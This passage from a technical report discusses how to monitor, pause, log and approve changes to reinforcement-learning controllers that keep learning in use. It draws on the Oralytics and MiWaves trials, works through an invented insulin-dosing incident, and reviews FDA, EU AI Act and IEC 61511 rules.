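| Stopping treatment or control | Dangerous within hours in type 1 diabetes | Often possible, at a cost |
| Taking over by hand | Possible for a few doses a day, but not every five minutes overnight | Operators on shift can do it, if they keep the skill |
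| Knowledge of the system | General equations, with hidden personal traits | Design data and equations, with hidden wear and drift |
| Delay | Hours for a dose, years for complications | Minutes for many valves, months for filter wear |
| Similar cases to learn from | Many people, who respond differently | Often only one plant of its kind |
| Brief violations | A mild low is usually treatable; a severe one can kill | Acceptable for comfort, but not for a vessel's pressure |
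| Who bears the harm | The patient, who can consent | The owner, but also workers and neighbours, who may have had no say |
| Learning tried in use | One person's dose settings, weekly, without reinforcement learning | Chiller settings, retrained daily with reinforcement learning |

Industrial plants can differ more from each other than they do from medical settings. A chiller plant can tolerate small errors and has a conventional controller ready to take over, so a learner can experiment there several times a day. A drinking-water plant also has interlocks and operators, but shutting it down won't bring back badly treated water that has already reached people's homes. A learner that sets the chemical dose there therefore faces risks closer to those of an insulin pump than to those of a chiller.

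## Monitoring, stopping and approving changes

Once a learning system is live, someone has to notice when it fails, stop it, and decide whether it may change again. The best-documented examples are two health apps that kept learning from their users: Oralytics, which aimed to improve tooth-brushing, and MiWaves, which aimed to reduce cannabis use. Twice a day, each app's algorithm decided whether to send the user a prompt.

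### Two trials that learned while running

*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes Oralytics. The trial enrolled 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles for 70 days each. The state included the time of day, recent brushing, recent prompts and whether the person had opened the app the day before. The reward was brushing quality, measured in seconds, minus a penalty for sending too many prompts. Every Sunday the algorithm updated one shared policy with all patients' data. MiWaves enrolled 122 people aged 18 to 25 for 30 days each, updated its policy daily and rewarded engagement with the app.

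To check whether Oralytics had really learned, the team reran the trial 500 times in a simulator in which prompts had no advantage in the situation under study. In some situations the real results stood out from these reruns. For example, the algorithm had learned to favour evening prompts for people who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app. In one morning situation, however, the apparent learning was no greater than chance would produce. When a learned setting changes in a dosing system, its supervisors also have to judge whether the change reflects real learning or chance.

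*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) grades faults by severity. A red fault harms participants' experience or ruins the data, and needs immediate attention. A yellow fault stops the algorithm from learning or personalising. A green fault needs a written record so that analysts can allow for it later. Red and yellow faults trigger an automatic email to the developers.

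The teams also chose fallbacks in advance. Every morning, Oralytics saved a schedule for the next 70 days on each phone, so prompts could continue if the connection failed. If the algorithm couldn't build a schedule, Oralytics sent each prompt with a probability of 0.5.

| Trial | Fault | Grade | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | The algorithm went down twice, affecting 23 and then 24 people | Yellow | Phones used their stored schedules |
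| Oralytics | The algorithm lost contact with its database three times | Yellow | It sent prompts with a probability of 0.5 |
| Oralytics | App data was missing for one person on six days and for another on two | Yellow | The algorithm left the affected data out of its updates |
| Oralytics | Other software sent blank schedules to some phones | Green | Staff noticed, and developers fixed it the next business day |
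| MiWaves | The server ran out of memory twice, which crashed the system | Red | Developers added memory and a new alarm |
| MiWaves | The algorithm's list still included people who had left, so some participants got treatment meant for others | Yellow | Developers fixed it within a day |

The monitoring of Oralytics had gaps. An engineering fault made the data from seven participants unusable. This meets the definition of a red fault, but the published table of faults leaves it out.

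One MiWaves alarm may also not have worked. It was meant to go off whenever someone received prompts at more than 80% or fewer than 20% of a week's 14 decisions. With a constant prompt probability of 0.5, chance alone would trigger it in 1.3% of weeks, or about six times among 122 people over four weeks. Any other constant probability would trigger it more often. Trella and colleagues report no such alarms. The probabilities may have varied enough within each week to prevent them, or the check may not have worked as described. A team can test whether an alarm works before a trial by feeding it a known fault.

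### What carries over to dosing

Live learning was acceptable in these trials because a wrong action meant sending an unhelpful message or failing to send a useful one, and the next decision came within a day. Both algorithms could therefore keep the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, so they regularly tried both sending and not sending in every situation.

Neither the fallbacks nor the fault grades transfer to insulin dosing. Choosing a dose by coin toss is unsafe, and a stored schedule could give mealtime insulin for a meal the patient doesn't eat. People also respond so differently to insulin that giving one patient another's dose would be a red fault. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) note in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that when an action can have side effects, as a drug can, the patient's current state restricts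 which actions the algorithm may choose.

Logging, grading faults, planning fallbacks and keeping components separate do transfer. In MiWaves, the algorithm and the software that delivered its prompts shared one machine, and a memory problem crashed both. An insulin pump should therefore run its shield and fallback separately from the learner, so they still work if the learner crashes.

### Recording each dose

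Investigators need to be able to reconstruct any dose exactly. For every decision, the log should contain:

- the glucose readings as the policy received them, with the sensor's own timestamps
- announced meals, the estimate of insulin on board, and any value the software filled in for missing data
- the policy version, the probability of the chosen dose and the random seed
- the dose the policy proposed, any change by the shield or a person, and the amount the pump delivered

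For every update, the log should also contain the data used, the settings before and after, the test result and the approver's name.

Logs need to keep any estimates the algorithm used in place of missing data. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, describe a failure in HeartSteps, an app that encouraged walking. When step counts arrived late, the algorithm used estimates. The real counts later overwrote those estimates, so nobody could reconstruct the decisions based on them. With insulin, a log that showed only the corrected glucose reading could make a reasonable dose look reckless or hide the reason for a dangerous one.

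The way to test a log is to replay it. In Oralytics and MiWaves, researchers recomputed the policy's settings after each update and compared them with the stored ones. A dosing system could do the same each night with that day's doses. If a replayed dose differs from the recorded one, either the log is incomplete or the software isn't doing what its designers think.

### Alarms, pauses and returns

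A dosing system can respond to trouble by pausing learning, going back to the last accepted policy, or going back to the baseline. The limits below are examples, and clinicians would have to set the real ones for each patient.

| Sign | Example limit | Learning | Doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No valid glucose reading | 15 minutes | Pause | Baseline background insulin, with no automatic corrections |
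| Sensor disagrees with a fingerprick | More than 20%, twice in a row | Pause and exclude that sensor's data | Baseline, guided by fingerpricks |
| Shield changes unusually many doses | Twice the rate in the release test, over a day | Pause | Last accepted policy |
| Time below 70 mg/dL rises | Above 3.9% in a week, when 2% is normal | Pause | Last accepted policy |
| Glucose below 54 mg/dL | One episode of 15 minutes | Pause | Baseline until a clinician has reviewed it |
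| Replayed dose differs from the log | One mismatch | Pause | Baseline |

The last accepted policy is the right choice when it has a good record and the trouble began after an update. If the cause is unknown or the trouble continues, the baseline is safer. The limit on shield interventions is relative because some shields, such as the one Kwon and colleagues tested, intervene constantly.

A weekly average can be slow to detect harm, as the 3.9% limit shows. Suppose time below range averages 2% and varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If the days are independent, a seven-day average has a standard deviation of 3 ÷ √7, or 1.13 points. Assuming that average is normally distributed, a limit of 2 + 1.645 × 1.13 = 3.9% gives a false alarm in 5% of weeks, or two or three times a year. If the true figure doubles to 4%, the alarm goes off in only about 55% of weeks,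 so detection takes almost two weeks on average. A single serious low therefore needs its own alarm.

The system should be able to pause or return to the baseline automatically, but only a person should restart it, as with Google's chiller controller. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that adjust treatment automatically from a body measurement, including automatic insulin systems. It recommends that makers define when a device enters and leaves each mode and show the user which mode is active.

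### A fallback that allows for earlier doses

Changing the controller doesn't remove the insulin it has already given. A simple projection shows whether the baseline can take over safely:

projected glucose = current glucose − correction factor × insulin on board

This assumes no food or exercise and a background rate that matches the person's needs. On the afternoon of stacked doses, the projection at 16:00 was 145 − 40 × 2.125 = 60 mg/dL. A baseline that accounts for the active insulin gives no more insulin, but the patient's glucose still falls too low and they need carbohydrate.

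If the learner crashes and the baseline starts with no record of earlier doses, the result is worse. At a reading of 145, it calculates a dose as if no insulin were active and gives another 0.6 units. Glucose then falls to 36, the same as if the faulty policy had stayed in control. The pump should therefore keep its own record of delivered insulin. If that record is lost, the baseline should give no correction doses until the longest plausible duration of insulin action has passed. It can't stop all insulin for that long, because someone with type 1 diabetes would be in danger within hours.

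If the fallback is manual dosing, the person also has to remember how to dose by hand. The FDA warns that automation can make users complacent and erode their skills, and recommends that clinical studies record how users respond when a fault triggers a fallback.

### An incident from first sign to restart

In this invented case, a learner sets one person's background insulin rate once a week. The person has a correction factor of 40 and needs 1.0 unit an hour. Version 12 (the last accepted policy) and the baseline both give that rate overnight, without corrections. A new sensor reads 30 mg/dL too high.

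| Time | Fingerprick (mg/dL) | Sensor (mg/dL) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 07:00 | 118 | 148 | The readings differ by 25%, but the alarm requires two disagreements in a row |
| Sunday, 12:00 | None | 150 on average each morning | The learner sees readings above the target of 120, and version 13 raises the rate to 1.2 units an hour |
| Monday, 05:00 | 72 | 102 | The person wakes up sweating, and a second disagreement sets off the alarm |

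The extra 0.2 units an hour lowered glucose by 8 mg/dL an hour, from 120 at 23:00 to 72 at 05:00. The sensor's low alarm would not have sounded until the true value reached 40. The same sensor measured time below range as zero, so only a separate measurement could reveal the fault.

The alarm pauses learning and returns the pump to the baseline rate of 1.0 unit an hour. But if each dose acts evenly over four hours, 0.4 units of the extra insulin are still active, enough to lower glucose from 72 to 56 mg/dL. A calculator that counts only mealtime and correction doses would leave out this insulin. The pump counts all insulin and prompts the person to eat 15 grams of carbohydrate, which at 4 mg/dL per gram raises the projected glucose to 116 mg/dL.

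Later that morning the person replaces the sensor, and three fingerpricks agree with the new one. On Tuesday an engineer replays the log. Every replayed dose matches the recorded one, so the software worked as designed on false readings. The engineer marks the old sensor's data as unusable but doesn't delete them. Rerunning Sunday's update without them gives 1.0 unit an hour, which confirms the cause. The team withdraws version 13 and checks whether other patients' rates rose after a sensor change.

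On Wednesday, after two uneventful nights on the baseline, a clinician approves a return to version 12. Learning stays off until the new sensor has provided seven mornings of data. The sensor has provided only six by the next Sunday, so the learner skips that update and resumes a week later.

The team also wants a single disagreement to block the next update, a rule that would have prevented the incident. This rule changes the learning procedure, not just one patient's rate, so the team has to find out whether the change needs outside approval.

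### What the FDA allows

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a way to approve changes in advance. The maker of an AI-enabled device submits a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop, validate and apply them, and their possible effects. If the FDA accepts the plan as part of the device's application, the maker can make these "pre-authorized" changes (Ropes & Gray, 2024) without applying again for each one. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that other changes can still require a new application.

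For the invented learner, a plan might allow the background rate to change by up to 20% a week and 30% in total, using data from a sensor that agrees with fingerprick readings. Version 13 would have met both limits on the rate but failed the sensor condition. The new blocking rule would be covered only if the plan had provided for it.

This guidance therefore supports updates in approved steps. Its 2023 draft included both automatic and manual changes, so a plan could in principle allow weekly adjustments without the agency reviewing each one. The guidance doesn't fit open-ended learning, because the maker can't describe and validate changes without knowing their limits.

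The FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices neither permits nor forbids continuous learning. The agency asks makers who use machine learning to describe the model, its training and how well the test population represents the intended patients, and to consult it before applying if they need more specific advice. The guidance is not binding, but a maker who departs from it must still show that the device is safe and effective.

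### What the EU allows

Under the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. If the system keeps learning after release, Article 43 provides that a change isn't substantial when the provider specified the change at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

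Article 15 also requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort the data used later. A dosing system can create this risk when its doses determine which glucose responses it learns from. Other articles require automatic logs and a way for people to interrupt the system.

These high-risk duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need outside assessment under EU product law, which would include an automatic insulin doser. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as safety components in water supply. A controller at an ordinary chemical plant may fall into neither group. In the meantime, the doser's maker must still follow EU medical-device law, which requires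 an independent assessment body to approve substantial changes to a high-risk device.

### What IEC 61511 requires of plants

IEC 61511 is the international standard for safety instrumented systems, such as interlocks, in the process industries. The 2016 edition requires a plant to analyse how a change would affect safety and have the change authorised before modifying such a system. The plant must then test the modified system, update its records and train the people affected. An interlock that rewrote its own logic from live data could not go through these steps, so the standard in effect allows discrete, approved changes but not continuous learning inside the safety system.

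A learned policy that sets a valve or a chemical feed is usually part of the ordinary control system. Under IEC 61511, that system should be sufficiently separate from the safety system. The standard doesn't specifically permit or forbid learning in the control system, but it requires the plant to compare how often its interlocks have to act with the rate assumed in the original hazard analysis. If a new policy makes them act more often, the plant has to revisit that analysis, even if the interlocks themselves haven't changed.

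A practical approach is for the plant's management-of-change process to approve a range for each setting, a maximum speed of change and the updating procedure. New versions within those limits could then go into use once they pass their release test, while wider limits, a new reward or a new sensor would need fresh approval. The approvers should include someone responsible for safety who doesn't benefit from the energy savings.

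### Consent and independent boards

A trial on patients needs further approvals. An ethics board at the University of California, Los Angeles, approved the Oralytics protocol and consent procedures. In the United States, a trial of an experimental insulin-dosing system that could seriously harm participants would also need the FDA's permission.

Before consenting to live learning, participants should know that the rule choosing their doses will change, how much it can change, and whether some doses will be chosen partly to gather information. If participants share a policy, they should also know that other people's data will affect their treatment. If the team later wants to widen the permitted range, it should ask for their consent again.

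Trella and colleagues point out that trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health must register their design in advance, including any learning algorithm. Unplanned changes make it hard for others to know what treatment participants received. A dosing trial should therefore register its pause and return rules as part of the treatment, so that concern about unplanned changes doesn't discourage anyone from stopping a dangerous policy.

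An independent data and safety monitoring board reviews harm during a trial and can recommend stopping it. For a learning system, the board needs results for each policy version, because a total across versions can hide one that did harm. It should also see how often the shield, the fallbacks and the clinicians intervened. If the board meets every three months and the policy updates weekly, about 13 new versions will appear between meetings, so the board has to agree to the automatic stopping rules before the first patient is treated. The team should also convene the board after any severe event.
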